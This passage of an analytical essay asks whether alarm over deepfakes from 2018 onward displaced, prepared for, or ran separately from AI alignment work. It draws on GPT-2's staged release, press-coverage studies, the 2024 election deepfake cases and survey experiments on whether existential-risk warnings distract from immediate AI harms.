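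A laboratory therefore has to decide not only whether to publish, but also what to release, when, and to whom. It can release a finished program, the trained model, the code, or only a paper. It can wait for a set date, for a review every two months, or for someone else to reproduce the work. It can also limit access to people it has approved, although Ovadya and Whittlestone complained that researchers vetting requests often relied on haphazard googling. They did not recommend any one combination, and they listed reasons why the effort might fail. For example, two papers that are harmless separately can be dangerous together, and a rival can publish what a careful group withholds.

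They argued that people should start developing norms now, whatever the harm so far, if they expect much more powerful systems fairly soon and expect the potential for harm to grow with them. Otherwise, there is little reason to act early. This is the most careful version of the preparation view. It depends on a forecast about AI that many researchers in 2019 did not share, rather than on deepfakes being a serious threat.

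### The staged release of GPT-2

OpenAI had begun testing such norms in practice five months earlier with GPT-2, a program trained to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text. GPT-2 could continue almost any opening, often for several coherent paragraphs. *Better language models and their implications* (2019), published on February 14, announced that OpenAI would not release the full model because of "concerns about malicious applications". The company released a much smaller version instead and called this "an experiment in responsible disclosure", borrowing a computer security term for warning the maker of a faulty program before telling the public. Packt Hub, a trade site, reported that OpenAI also wanted governments to monitor AI's effects on society and track its capabilities.

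Versions of GPT-2 differed in their number of parameters, the adjustable values that training sets. More parameters generally meant longer and more coherent text.

| Version | Released in 2019 | Share of full size | What OpenAI published with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | February 14 | 8% | A paper and code for generating text |
| 355 million | May | 23% | Samples from the larger models and a simple detector |
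| 774 million | August | 50% | A technical report and a model agreement for sharing with partners |
| 1.5 billion | November 5 | 100% | Code and the full model, partly to help people detect its output |

OpenAI partly improvised the trial. According to MIT Technology Review, it switched from withholding the model to a "staged release" in May, three months after the announcement. Clark admitted in his testimony that OpenAI was unsure how serious the threat was and did not know how to gather evidence about it systematically. He wrote that it had chosen caution partly to start a conversation about publication norms. OpenAI planned to release a version, watch how people used it, and let outside researchers study the larger ones before deciding on the next step.

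By August these researchers had some results, which OpenAI summarised when it released the third version. Cornell researchers found that 72 percent of one group of readers judged GPT-2's news articles credible, compared with 83 percent for real articles from The New York Times. A person had picked out some of the better samples, as a propagandist would. Automatic detectors had accuracy rates in the low to mid 90s, but OpenAI thought a usable one would need to be right at least 99.9 percent of the time. Because most text is honest, even a small error rate can affect many innocent writers. If a website screened a million posts written by people, a detector that was wrong about 5 percent of them would wrongly flag 50,000, while one that was wrong about 0.1 percent would flag 1,000.

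When OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model, it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far." It had found some discussion of using the model for spam and phishing, but no code, instructions or actual cases. It conceded that it could not know about every threat and that a determined group could build its own version before the release. By August it had spoken with more than five groups that had reproduced GPT-2, and the chipmaker NVIDIA had trained a model of the same type about five times as large. The absence of misuse is therefore poor evidence that holding back the model prevented any. It fits at least as well with the explanation that propagandists did not yet find text of this quality worth the effort.

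The decision annoyed many researchers from the start. On February 15 Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the teaching group fast.ai, described a largely negative reaction, with colleagues complaining that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI wanted media attention. Howard thought the case for releasing the model had received too little careful attention, and he set it out in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019) without claiming to know the right answer. Oren Etzioni, who headed the Allen Institute for AI, questioned in MIT Technology Review "whether all the fanfare was warranted." The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* defended OpenAI, arguing that fake text had never been so easy to produce and that AI research could not continue sustainably unless developers considered how people might misuse their models.

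The charge that OpenAI was seeking publicity is hard to settle, because a company can enjoy attention and also be worried. OpenAI took steps that a stunt would not have required, such as spending nine months on the release and giving the unreleased model to four outside research groups. What other laboratories did is more informative. Etzioni's own institute, working with the University of Washington, initially held back the large versions of its news generator, Grover. Hugging Face, a company that distributes AI models, decided not to release the large version of a chatbot based on GPT-2, and the start-up AI21 Labs released only a small version of its text generator. Other developers evidently thought the procedure worth copying, though they may also have wanted to avoid criticism.

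### Descent or resemblance

The preparation view also requires that staged release led to something people later used against other AI risks. Later practices that resemble staged release may have come from somewhere else.

The early links are well documented. Clark and Amodei helped write the Malicious Use report, Amodei also co-wrote the GPT-2 technical paper, and Clark explained the release to Congress. Howard drew on the Malicious Use report the day after the announcement. Ovadya and Whittlestone cited the report and the GPT-2 paper, and OpenAI listed their work, along with Clark's testimony, in its August timeline. These people were clearly reading one another's work and working on a common problem.

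GPT-2's staged release most clearly influenced a later proposal for audits, which cited the release and followed its reasoning. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a long survey of large models that people can adapt to many tasks, described GPT-2's first limited release as an attempt to gain time to test for bias, prepare for misuse and let society adjust. It recommended that independent auditors examine models during a staged release. It also proposed that a neutral "staged release board" or federal auditors help decide who got early access, since a company might cut off an auditor who reported something embarrassing. Such audits could also have served alignment, but they were only a proposal.

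Staged release was meant to give society time to prepare for a new model. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) noted that some people still recommended it four years after the argument over GPT-2, but also described a case in which it failed. In 2022 Stability AI first let people use its image generator, Stable Diffusion, on the company's own servers, intending to release the model later. The model leaked after 12 days, leaving little time to prepare for a tool far more useful to makers of deepfakes than GPT-2 was.

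In 2021 Whittlestone and Clark proposed that governments monitor AI development. Both had worked on fake media in 2019, and Clark had already asked Congress for standard measures and government staff who could assess AI progress. The overlap in people is certain and the two requests are very similar, but it is less clear that deepfakes gave Clark the idea. When he testified, he was already on the steering committee of the AI Index, a Stanford-led project that measures AI progress of all kinds, and OpenAI had asked for government monitoring that February. The hearing seems more likely to have given him a chance to ask for something he already wanted. Governments did hire such staff from 2023, in the AI safety institutes, but by then they were worried about much more than fake media. China's algorithm registry, which covers services that generate or alter media with AI, may be a better place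 to look for a government tool that grew out of concern about deepfakes.

The evidence is weaker for structured access, in which a developer keeps control of a model and lets people use it through a monitored service. Brundage and colleagues described a very similar arrangement, "central access", in 2018. OpenAI adopted structured access in 2020 for GPT-2's successor, GPT-3, which customers used over the internet. But Brundage and colleagues had taken the idea from businesses that already sold services such as image recognition this way. A company that wants to charge for a model has a good reason to keep it on its own servers, even if it never considers forgery. Concern about misuse probably made the arrangement easier to defend, but it would be hard to show that OpenAI would have chosen differently without it.

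In 2023 Anthropic and OpenAI each published a policy that called for testing models for dangerous capabilities and strengthening safeguards as those capabilities grew. Anthropic modelled its safety levels on those of biology laboratories, where more dangerous microbes require stricter precautions. Ovadya and Whittlestone had recommended looking at the same biosafety levels in 2019. But these levels are widely known, and anyone designing rules for a hazardous technology might borrow them, so their work may not have influenced Anthropic's policy.

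Amodei and Clark, who were among Anthropic's founders, link the frameworks to the earlier work. But this link is weak evidence that deepfakes shaped the frameworks. Amodei was writing about alignment in 2016, before he helped write about misuse in 2018, and he would probably have cared about testing powerful models even if deepfakes had never existed. GPT-2 may have added experience of making a release decision under public criticism.

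The frameworks also had to address misalignment, which staged release could not. When OpenAI used staged release in 2019, it assumed that the danger began when outsiders got the model and that a small version would give some warning about a larger one. Both assumptions are reasonable when the threat is a propagandist who wants to write fake letters. But a misaligned system could do damage inside the company before any release, and its worst behaviour might appear only in the largest version. Measuring how fast AI improves is useful against either danger, so Clark's request for measurement applies to alignment much better than staged release does.

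This evidence supports a modest version of the preparation view. A small group of researchers gained experience with synthetic media, and some of what they developed reappeared in later proposals. Deepfakes in the strict sense contributed less, because the Oxford workshop came before them and GPT-2 generated only text. They mainly helped by creating an audience, since Congress wanted to hear about fake media in 2019 and invited someone who also had ideas about AI in general.

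### Whether false alarms cost later warnings their credibility

A serious objection to the preparation view is that the early practice could have left institutions worse prepared. A fire drill does little harm if everyone knows it is a drill, but people who mistake it for a real fire may be slower to leave the next time. OpenAI warned about malicious uses of GPT-2, released the whole model nine months later, and found no strong evidence of misuse. Someone who remembered this might reasonably pay less attention when the company warned about a more powerful system.

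People who doubted OpenAI's warning about fake text could easily have come to doubt what the company said about general AI, its main concern. Ovadya and Whittlestone recognised part of this danger in 2019, when they listed public confusion and even panic among the risks of restricting research, because restrictions can make an advance look more threatening than it is.

Some of the damage was immediate. The researchers Howard described lost patience within a day, long before there was any evidence about misuse, so they were reacting to the announcement itself. But the effect on other audiences seems to have been small. Several laboratories copied the procedure during the argument. Four months after the announcement, members of the House Intelligence Committee treated Clark as an expert, and none of them asked whether OpenAI had exaggerated. These audiences were fairly friendly, however, and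 their reactions do not show what the annoyed researchers thought when OpenAI next raised an alarm.

Whether GPT-2 counts as a false alarm depends on what OpenAI had predicted. It had announced a precaution, and a precaution can be sensible even if the harm never comes. If a company correctly estimates a one-in-five chance that people will seriously misuse a model, no serious misuse will follow four out of five such warnings, and an audience that counts each of those as a mistake will learn to ignore the one that proves right. Companies can guard against this by stating how likely they think the harm is and what evidence would change their minds. OpenAI did part of this in August 2019, when it said that misuse of the third version, or a finding by one of its partners, could delay the release of the full model. But Clark's testimony to Congress had included no estimate of how likely misuse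 was, so the committee could not judge how much the quiet months that followed should count against the warning.

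## The view that deepfakes and alignment were separate issues, and the press record

On the separate-tracks view, deepfakes and alignment overlapped very little, whereas both earlier views assume that they shared or competed for something, such as officials' attention or researchers' time. The public came to worry about deepfakes as an extension of the fake news that had caused alarm in 2016, and as a new kind of sexual abuse. Most of the people who took up those problems would not otherwise have worked on alignment. Deepfakes therefore displaced little alignment work, and what people learned from them was unlikely to reach alignment researchers.

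### Two older worries

Journalists were already worried about fake news when deepfakes arrived. BuzzFeed had found that the top fake stories about the 2016 American election drew more engagement on Facebook than the top stories from major news outlets. Donald Trump then began using "fake news" to describe reporting that criticised his administration. *Conjecturing fearful futures* (Wahl-Jorgensen and Carlson, 2021) describes deepfakes as the next stage of this worry, in which journalists feared for the standing of their profession.

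Many of the experts also came from this background. Hany Farid, a computer scientist at Berkeley whom reporters often quoted on deepfakes, had long worked on detecting altered photographs. Doermann and Watts, who testified at the June 2019 hearing, came from media forensics and the study of influence campaigns. Gavin Wilde, who later argued that the alarm was overdone, handled Russia and election security at the National Security Council in 2018 and 2019, according to *Rethinking Deepfake Response with Gavin Wilde* (Sherman, Wilde and Patja, 2025). None of the four appears to have left alignment to work on deepfakes.

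Sexual deepfakes received separate press coverage. Samantha Cole had been covering them for a year and a half when she reported in June 2019 on DeepNude, an app that turned photographs of clothed women into realistic nudes. Columbia Journalism Review's *After DeepNude, ideas for more conscientious coverage of synthetic media* (2019) credits her first reports with helping to push Reddit and Twitter to act against such material.

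Clark and the others who wrote the Malicious Use report are the obvious exceptions, since they cared about both fake media and the long-term dangers of AI. They were influential, but there were only a few of them, and the division seems to have lasted. LSE's *The Deepfake Blindspot in AI Governance* (2025) argues that media law, cybersecurity, financial regulation and AI governance still work separately, which lets people who misuse deepfakes exploit the gaps between them.

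Experts in separate fields can still compete for the same reporters and readers. An editor who wants one frightening story about AI this month may pick deepfakes over loss of control, even if no researcher has to choose between them. Studies of press coverage are the natural place to look for evidence of this competition.

### What reporters wrote about

Westerlund (2019), in *The Emergence of Deepfake Technology*, analysed 84 English-language articles published in 2018 or 2019 on the websites of 11 news companies. He collected them in August 2019 through Google News and the sites' own search boxes, taking between 2 and 16 from each company. He then sorted their claims about who makes deepfakes, what good and harm deepfakes do, and how to combat them.

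The articles gave him four main threats:

- journalists would struggle to tell real footage from fake;
- propagandists would interfere in elections and endanger national security;
- citizens would stop trusting information from the authorities;
- criminals would defraud or blackmail companies and individuals.

His study includes sexual images made without consent as an example of harmful deepfakes, but not as one of the four threats. The remedies he found were laws, company policies, education and technical tools.

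One sentence in the study comes close to the displacement view. Westerlund warns that faith in technical fixes may draw discussion away from why deepfakes exist and "what other threats AI can impose." But he sees the hunt for technical fixes as the distraction, rather than deepfakes themselves. He cites three articles from a single news company for the warning and does not name the other threats.

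Wahl-Jorgensen and Carlson used a larger sample and read it for themes. They searched Nexis, a news database, for English-language stories of at least 500 words, published from January 1, 2018 to July 1, 2019, that used "deepfake" or "deep fake" at least three times. They found 648 stories and kept 387 after removing duplicates, press releases, student newspapers and irrelevant items. Of these, 226 came from American outlets and 71 from British ones.

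The great majority of press coverage of deepfakes was gloomy. Journalists imagined powerful "bad actors", often the Russian or Chinese government or Trump, using deepfakes to undermine democracy. They tended to assume that ordinary people would fall for the fakes. They looked for a remedy in detection software, social media companies, more sceptical readers and, in the end, professional journalism.

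Journalists had hardly any real political cases to report, so they described imaginary ones in detail, a practice Wahl-Jorgensen and Carlson call "conjectured specificity". The Times of London asked readers to imagine a fake recording of Trump authorising a nuclear strike on North Korea. In October 2018 the Daily Star put the "point of no return for world" two years away. Several outlets also produced their own deepfakes. Australia's ABC made one of the prime minister, Malcolm Turnbull, and the Mail on Sunday made one of the actress Emma Thompson promoting Brexit, which she opposed.

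This matters for the displacement view, because one explanation for the lack of alignment stories is that newspapers prefer events to predictions. An earlier study of 18 years of headlines in the Israeli press found that reporters seldom speculated so freely about the future. Reporters covering deepfakes did, so the hypothetical nature of misalignment cannot be the whole reason it got less coverage. Wahl-Jorgensen and Carlson suggest that deepfakes also appealed to the press because they threatened journalism directly, and because every story about them was an argument for having trained people check the facts. Misalignment gave journalists no such role. If that is why the press favored deepfakes, it would have covered them heavily whether or not alignment was an alternative.

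Two other studies give sexual abuse more prominence. Gosse and Burkell (2020) found that news articles defined the problem in four ways: deepfakes are too easy to make and distribute, they create false beliefs, they undermine the political process, or they are sexual content made without consent. The press gave politics the most weight. Yadlin-Segal and Oppenheim (2021), in *Whose dystopia is it anyway?*, studied the stories that journalists around the world told about deepfakes and the regulation those stories seemed to call for. In the three narratives they found, deepfakes destroy a shared sense of social and political reality, enable the abuse and harassment of women online, or blur the line between real and fake.

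| Study | AI | Platforms | Politics | Women's safety | Long-term AI risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Westerlund | The forger's tool, and part of the remedy | Part of the remedy | A main threat | Among the examples only | A remark about unnamed "other threats" |
| Wahl-Jorgensen and Carlson | Many stories blame the technology | Blamed for spreading fakes | The main theme | In the stories, but outside the analysis | Absent |
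| Gosse and Burkell | Makes fakes too easy to produce | Fakes too easy to distribute | One of four problems | One of four problems | Not among the four |
| Yadlin-Segal and Oppenheim | The technology behind the fakes | The object of regulation | Loss of a shared reality | One of three narratives | Not among the three |

Wahl-Jorgensen and Carlson's study emphasizes politics partly because they set the sexual material aside to concentrate on democracy and journalism, but their account of the timing is still useful. Coverage in January and early February 2018 was about the Reddit group and its app for making fake pornography. It turned to politics with the fake Obama video, grew with the House hearing in mid-June 2019, and returned to pornography with DeepNude at the end of that month. The coverage rose and fell with events involving deepfakes, as the separate-tracks view predicts.

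Later research has found much the same concerns. Van Bruggen's master's thesis, *In deep(fake) water?* (2022), identified four frames on several major news sites: speculation about the future, threats to society, the question of who should take responsibility, and opportunities for business. Only the last was positive. Yip's master's thesis, *The news media coverage of organisational deepfake risks* (2023), examined 55 articles from the Financial Times and found more about dangers to society than about dangers to companies, even though the newspaper is written for business readers. *Artificial intelligence, deepfakes, and wars* (2026) used the war in Ukraine as its case and classified 308 articles from 19 newspapers in 19 countries by the actors behind deepfakes, the threats and the proposed solutions.

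People outside the press talked about deepfakes differently, and evidently did not just repeat the worries they read in newspapers. Zhou and Qiao (2025), in *Generating a Deepfake Frame*, used software to map Reddit discussions and found technology and entertainment at the centre, with words such as "voice", "actor" and "job", and consent at the edge.

### Why these studies cannot settle the question

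None of these researchers set out to measure displacement, and their methods would have made it hard to find. They chose only articles about deepfakes, so their press samples could not include stories about AI escaping human control that did not mention deepfakes. The samples also could not include stories that editors had turned down.

Wahl-Jorgensen and Carlson's three-mention rule would also have excluded an article on the dangers of AI that mentioned deepfakes once, next to killer robots and loss of control. Yet deepfakes and long-term risk were most likely to appear together in articles of that kind. They also discarded highly technical stories. Their sample begins in January 2018, three weeks after Cole's first article, so it has no period before the alarm for comparison. The absence of long-term risk from their findings therefore only weakly supports the separate-tracks view.

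A proper test of the displacement view would use a fixed set of newspapers from about 2015 to 2020. It would measure the monthly shares of AI stories that covered deepfakes and loss of control, and check whether individual reporters moved from one subject to the other. If the share on loss of control fell when the share on deepfakes rose, and the same reporters had written both kinds of story, that would be real evidence for the view.

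The nearest substitutes are studies of newspaper coverage of AI in general, two of which Van Bruggen summarises. Chuan and colleagues (2019) found that American newspapers had discussed ethics increasingly often in recent years. Sun and colleagues (2020) found that although some articles were sensational, arguments about AI's benefits were more common than arguments about its risks or limits. They also found that many articles presented AI as a contest between countries.

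Ordinary AI coverage was thus fairly hopeful, while deepfake coverage was bleak. If most stories about AI were about its benefits, alignment had little coverage to lose, and a deepfake story was more likely to replace a hopeful story than a worried one. The growing interest in ethics also counts against the idea that deepfakes used up the press's willingness to worry about AI. But "ethics" covers biased hiring software and face recognition as well as systems with the wrong goals, so alignment coverage could have shrunk while ethics coverage grew.

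### Whether the alarm was a moral panic

Wahl-Jorgensen and Carlson write that worst-case scenarios let journalists "generate a moral panic about something which could happen". If the alarm was a moral panic, it might have faded without much effect on AI policy.

The sociologist Stanley Cohen made "moral panic" a standard term in 1972 with a study of the British reaction to fights between two youth groups, the mods and the rockers. In 1994 Erich Goode and Nachman Ben-Yehuda proposed five criteria for recognising one:

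- concern about some group or behaviour rises sharply;
- people become hostile to those they hold responsible;
- there is wide agreement that the threat is real and serious;
- the concern is out of proportion to the actual harm;
- the concern appears suddenly and may disappear as fast.

Wahl-Jorgensen and Carlson do not apply these criteria, but much of their evidence is relevant to them. Concern rose, and agreement was wide enough that the Sun, a Nigerian newspaper, wrote, "Terrified yet? You should be". Hostility is harder to assess because the supposed culprits ranged from Reddit hobbyists to the Russian state, whereas Cohen's mods and rockers were identifiable young people. Journalists also aimed much of their anger at social media companies.

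The alarm does not fit the last criterion well, because it kept coming back. *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, written by Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan and published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, traces a series of similar fears. In 2019 people worried that GPT-2 would flood the world with false stories. They had the same worry about Meta's language model LLaMA in 2023 and about image editing on phones in 2024. The worry is also much older than AI. A 1912 American bill would have made it a crime to edit a photograph without the subject's consent, but it died in the Senate.

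Nobody could judge in 2019 whether the attention to deepfakes was proportionate, because most of the harm was still a forecast. The evidence since then supports a very different judgment for elections than for sexual abuse and fraud.

### The elections of 2024

Kapoor and Narayanan examined all 78 cases in WIRED magazine's database of AI-made content in elections around the world in 2024. They found no intent to deceive in 39 of them. Another four were financial scams that used politicians' faces, which left 35 cases of deceptive political content among the 74 political cases.

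Many of the honest uses were ordinary campaigning. Of 22 cases in which candidates or their supporters used AI to campaign, 19 seemed intended to improve their materials. A Californian candidate who had lost his voice to laryngitis typed his remarks and used a clone of his voice to read them out. In Venezuela, journalists used AI presenters to protect real ones from government punishment.

Kapoor and Narayanan estimated that making similar content without AI would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars in each of the deceptive cases. The best-known fake of the year was a recorded call that used a copy of President Biden's voice to ask people not to vote in the New Hampshire primary, and an impersonator could have recorded the same message. The Federal Communications Commission fined the man responsible $6 million under rules for such calls that apply with or without AI.

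Cheapfakes were far more common than deepfakes. Among the false claims it recorded about the American election, the News Literacy Project found cheapfakes seven times as often as AI-made content. In Bangladesh, cheapfakes were more than 20 times as common as deepfakes. CIVICUS (2025), an international alliance of civil society groups, lists cheapfakes among the most common threats across the Global South. Kapoor and Narayanan explain this by the demand for misinformation. They argue that people readily accept false stories that fit their existing beliefs, so a forger doesn't need good technology to convince them, and good technology will do little to persuade anyone else.

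However, both men had predicted this outcome before the elections, so they had some stake in it. WIRED could record only the fakes that somebody noticed, so its database might have missed a very successful fake. The number of cases also doesn't measure how many people saw each one. Still, Tech Policy Press's *Scrutinizing the Many Faces of Political Deepfakes*, which reports on Purdue University's separate database, also finds that most political deepfakes are not meant to mislead. Many are satire, and many others aim to make a candidate look good.

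The usual counterexample is Slovakia's 2023 election, which a pro-Russian candidate won after a fake recording came out that seemed to reveal election fraud. *Beyond the deepfake hype* (2024) disputes the claim that the recording swung the result, pointing to other reasons Slovak voters were particularly open to pro-Russian disinformation. It also notes that influence campaigns increasingly use encrypted messaging, where fakes are hard to count.

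Forecasters had reason to think that a fake video could hurt a politician. In *Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat*, an experiment with 2,085 people, Dan (2025) found that fake videos suggesting a sex, corruption or prejudice scandal substantially damaged the target's reputation, while text-only fakes did not. Fact checks by journalists reduced the damage. But participants in an experiment have to watch the video, whereas in an election a forger must first get it in front of voters who are undecided and paying attention.

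The political forecasts of 2018 and 2019 were therefore exaggerated, at least for the years up to 2024. On this part of the subject, "moral panic" is a harsh but defensible description.

### The harm that did grow

Sexual deepfakes were common before the political alarm reached its height. DeepTrace Lab, a cybersecurity start-up in Amsterdam, counted 14,678 deepfake videos online, almost twice as many as a year before, according to the British magazine Prospect. Pornography accounted for 96 percent of them, and all of it targeted women. Between July 2019 and 2020, people also publicly shared fake nude photos of about 104,852 women, some of whom seemed to be under age, according to a Sensity AI finding cited by New Zealand's Classification Office. Raza reported that AI-made videos of child sexual abuse numbered in the thousands by 2025.

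Fraud followed a similar course. Some of Westerlund's articles from 2019 already described criminals who faked an executive's voice to request an urgent money transfer, and Yip mentions a British company that lost €220,000 to a deepfake. Yip also cites a 2020 survey in which only 28 percent of British cybersecurity decision-makers had taken measures against deepfakes, though another 41 percent planned to within two years. Raza's review suggests that cloned-voice scams later became one of the two main kinds of deepfake harm.

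If anything, the press was not alarmed enough about these subjects. Prospect argued that an exclusive focus on elections distracted people from the abuse of women, which was already happening. Like Raza's count of detection papers, this concerns one deepfake harm crowding out another. That is more plausible than deepfakes crowding out alignment, because a reporter writing one deepfake story has to choose which victims to lead with. Still, Gosse and Burkell found sexual abuse among the press's main themes, as did Yadlin-Segal and Oppenheim, so the crowding out was far from complete.

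### Institutions as a backstop, and whether the warnings worked

Wilde thinks the alarm led people to look for the wrong kind of remedy. In *Pyrite or Panic?*, Wilde accepts that deepfakes have become easier to make and harder to recognise, but argues for institutional backstops rather than digital ones. A backstop here is something people can rely on when they can't judge a recording themselves. For example, a newspaper can telephone a campaign before it publishes a clip, and a court can require someone to vouch for a tape, both without software that spots fakes.

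The argument rests partly on doubts about propaganda in general. Wilde (2024), in *From Panic to Policy*, contends that American fears of foreign propaganda "may be both misplaced and misguided", because it remains unclear how what people watch or read affects what they believe. If Wilde is right, the people best placed to deal with political deepfakes are editors, judges and election officials. Hardly any of them would have spent 2019 on alignment instead, and their experience with forged recordings would not help anyone find a wrong goal in an AI system. This is probably the strongest case for the separate-tracks view, but it applies only to the response Wilde recommends, and governments also funded a good deal of detection research.

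Tech Policy Press's *In Post-Authenticity AI Age, Knowledge Institutions Matter More Than Ever* agrees that institutions matter more than detection tools, but warns that they are eroding. That erosion would weaken Wilde's remedy, but it would do little to strengthen the case for digital remedies, which also need trusted institutions. A certificate that a video is authentic won't persuade someone who distrusts its issuer.

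The forecast is also hard to judge because a warning that leads people to take precautions can look like a false alarm afterwards. The warnings may be why elections went better than people feared. Newsrooms trained staff to check footage, and in the last weeks of the 2024 American campaign Google and OpenAI stopped their chatbots from answering questions about the election. Dan's results suggest that fact-checking can limit the damage from a fake.

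Cheapfakes may have been more common than deepfakes because scrutiny had made deepfakes risky for propagandists, or because cheapfakes were easier to make and worked just as well. The second explanation seems more likely, since cheapfakes were also more common in India and Bangladesh, where conditions were very different from those in the United States. But nobody has tested this by comparing similar elections with and without the precautions.

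Sexual deepfakes are the best-documented case of a warning that led to action, but they are also the hardest to reconcile with the idea that warnings prevented harm. Websites banned the videos within weeks of Cole's reports, yet their number kept growing. Without the bans there might have been more of them, or they might have been easier to find, but an early, accurate warning and a quick response from the platforms were not enough to prevent the harm.

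## Whether worry about one AI risk reduces worry about another

The press studies could not show whether stories about deepfakes reduced attention to alignment. Survey experiments come closer, because researchers can randomly assign what people read and then ask what worries them. The displacement view requires that worries compete, so that someone alarmed by fake videos is less concerned about AI systems escaping human control. The preparation view is more plausible if worries reinforce each other, so that someone who has taken one warning about AI seriously is more likely to take the next one seriously. On the separate-tracks view, neither effect should be large.

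Nearly all the research is about the distraction hypothesis, the claim that talk of human extinction distracts people from harm AI already does, such as biased decisions, lost jobs and deepfake pornography. Critics have made this claim most loudly since 2023. Little research covers the reverse, whether attention to present harms reduces worry about extinction. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) splits the distraction hypothesis into two claims: talk of extinction has certain effects, such as more hype and investment, and these effects draw attention away from present harms. The paper casts doubt on both. It suggests that ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the investment, and that the investment may in turn explain much of the worry about extinction. More investment also would not necessarily make anyone neglect present harms.

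The displacement view is the same kind of argument with the two dangers swapped, and it is open to a similar doubt. If officials talked more about misuse after 2018, that may be because the generators had improved. The paper allows that talk of extinction could distract people if it is very abstract, concerns only future systems and openly plays down current harms. By the same reasoning, a deepfake story that mocked fears of runaway machines would be more likely to draw concern away from alignment than one that never mentioned them.

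### Three experiments with headlines

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested the distraction hypothesis on 10,800 people. Hoes and Gilardi preregistered their hypotheses and methods. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. They balanced the samples for gender and political ideology and let nobody take part twice.

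One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Other groups read about AI's immediate risks or its benefits, and a control group read no headlines. To keep the style uniform, Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines to read like those in The New York Times.

Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. In February, they rated how likely AI was to cause, or be capable of causing, each problem. Hoes and Gilardi later thought this "capability" question might mix up how likely a problem was with how serious it would be. In May, they instead asked how likely an outcome was within ten years and how much impact it would have if it happened. In June, they asked about capability, likelihood and impact.

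The table gives the effect of reading about existential risk, in points on the rating scale. The p-value is the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least that large, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi preregistered 69 hypotheses, and three or four would pass that test by chance even if none were true, so they also calculated adjusted p-values that set a stricter standard.

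| What participants rated | Experiment and scale | Effect | Adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability for existential harm | February, 1 to 5 | +0.28 | under 0.01 |
| | June, 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | June, 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| Capability for immediate harm | February, 1 to 5 | +0.18 | under 0.01 |
| | June, 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | June, 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Impact of immediate harm | May, 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
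| | June, 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | May, 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | June, 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

The headlines made people think AI was more capable of existential harm. Six of the seven ratings for immediate harm also rose, although only February's rise is clearly more than chance. If people had a fixed amount of worry to divide between risks, the ratings for immediate harm should have fallen.

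The exception is the May result for impact, a drop of 0.42 points that misses the usual threshold for statistical significance by 0.001. The miss is too narrow to justify ignoring the result, but the June experiment, which had a larger sample, gives a better reason to doubt it because it found a small rise. The June coefficient and its unadjusted p-value of 0.45 imply a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4, so a drop as large as May's is unlikely for the Americans who took part in June. But half of the May sample was British, and nobody repeated the test in Britain.

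The article's title is therefore a little stronger than its results, which show no consistent evidence of distraction. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes said more carefully that debate about distant dangers does not automatically make people less alert to current ones.

Hoes and Gilardi measured whether warnings about existential risk reduced concern about immediate risks, which in their study include deepfake pornography and misinformation. For the displacement view to be right, warnings about deepfakes must reduce concern about loss of control. None of these figures measure that effect, and it could differ from the one Hoes and Gilardi studied. People who have just read about extinction may still take fraud seriously, but reading about fraud could make extinction seem either far-fetched by comparison or easier to believe.

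Some participants in the experiments read about immediate risks, and their responses could help show whether worry about those risks reduces worry about existential risk. The article's text gives no coefficient for how those headlines changed concern about existential risk, though a graph shows each group's average ratings in June. Hoes and Gilardi have deposited their data in a public archive, so calculating the effect should be quick and require no new experiment.

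Even that figure would be an imperfect guide to 2018. The study's immediate risks included bias and job losses as well as fakes. An existential catastrophe is only the extreme case of misalignment, so the press officer's misleading report would not count as one. The participants had also lived with ChatGPT and public warnings about extinction for a year or more.

People new to the subject of AI risk may react more strongly to hearing about it. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) surveyed people before and after a Harvard talk and debate on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Of those who had known little about the subject, 60 percent raised their estimate of the risk and none lowered it. Among self-described experts, none raised their estimate and 20 percent lowered it. Only 89 people completed both surveys, they had chosen to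 attend, and there was no comparison group. Soares works for MIRI, which campaigns on this risk. But if newcomers are generally easier to move, the first deepfake stories could have shifted opinion more than headlines did in 2024, because so few readers in 2018 had settled views about AI.

### Searches and followers in 2023

In December 2023, an AI governance researcher examined whether concern about extinction from AI had distracted people from its present harms, looking at what people did rather than what they told pollsters. Interest in extinction risk had jumped that spring, after the release of GPT-4, an open letter calling for a pause in AI development, and a statement on extinction risk signed by leading scientists and executives. If that interest had drawn attention away from present harms, the people and groups working on those harms should have suffered.

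By late 2023, warnings about extinction from AI had not, on the whole, drawn attention away from AI's present harms. Several prominent critics of those harms were gaining Twitter followers faster than before, and their organisations were still winning grants. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued in October, dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and job losses. Britain's AI Safety Summit in November was more consistent with the idea that extinction warnings distract from present harms, since three of its four roundtables on risk covered subjects related to extinction.

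The researcher also built a causal model of Google searches. General interest in AI can increase searches for both extinction and other risks, such as biased algorithms, so the two may rise together even if neither affects the other. The researcher therefore accounted for general interest in AI and treated any remaining association as the effect of interest in extinction on searches for other risks. This interpretation is valid only if no other unmeasured cause drives both.

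The estimates are in standard deviations, a measure of how much searches for a topic usually vary. When searches about extinction rose by one standard deviation, the model put the effect on three other topics as follows:

- the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI: +0.3, with a 95 percent interval of 0.06 to 0.49;
- copyright: −0.3, with an interval of −0.44 to −0.10;
- "AI ethics": −0.1, with an interval of −0.24 to −0.02.

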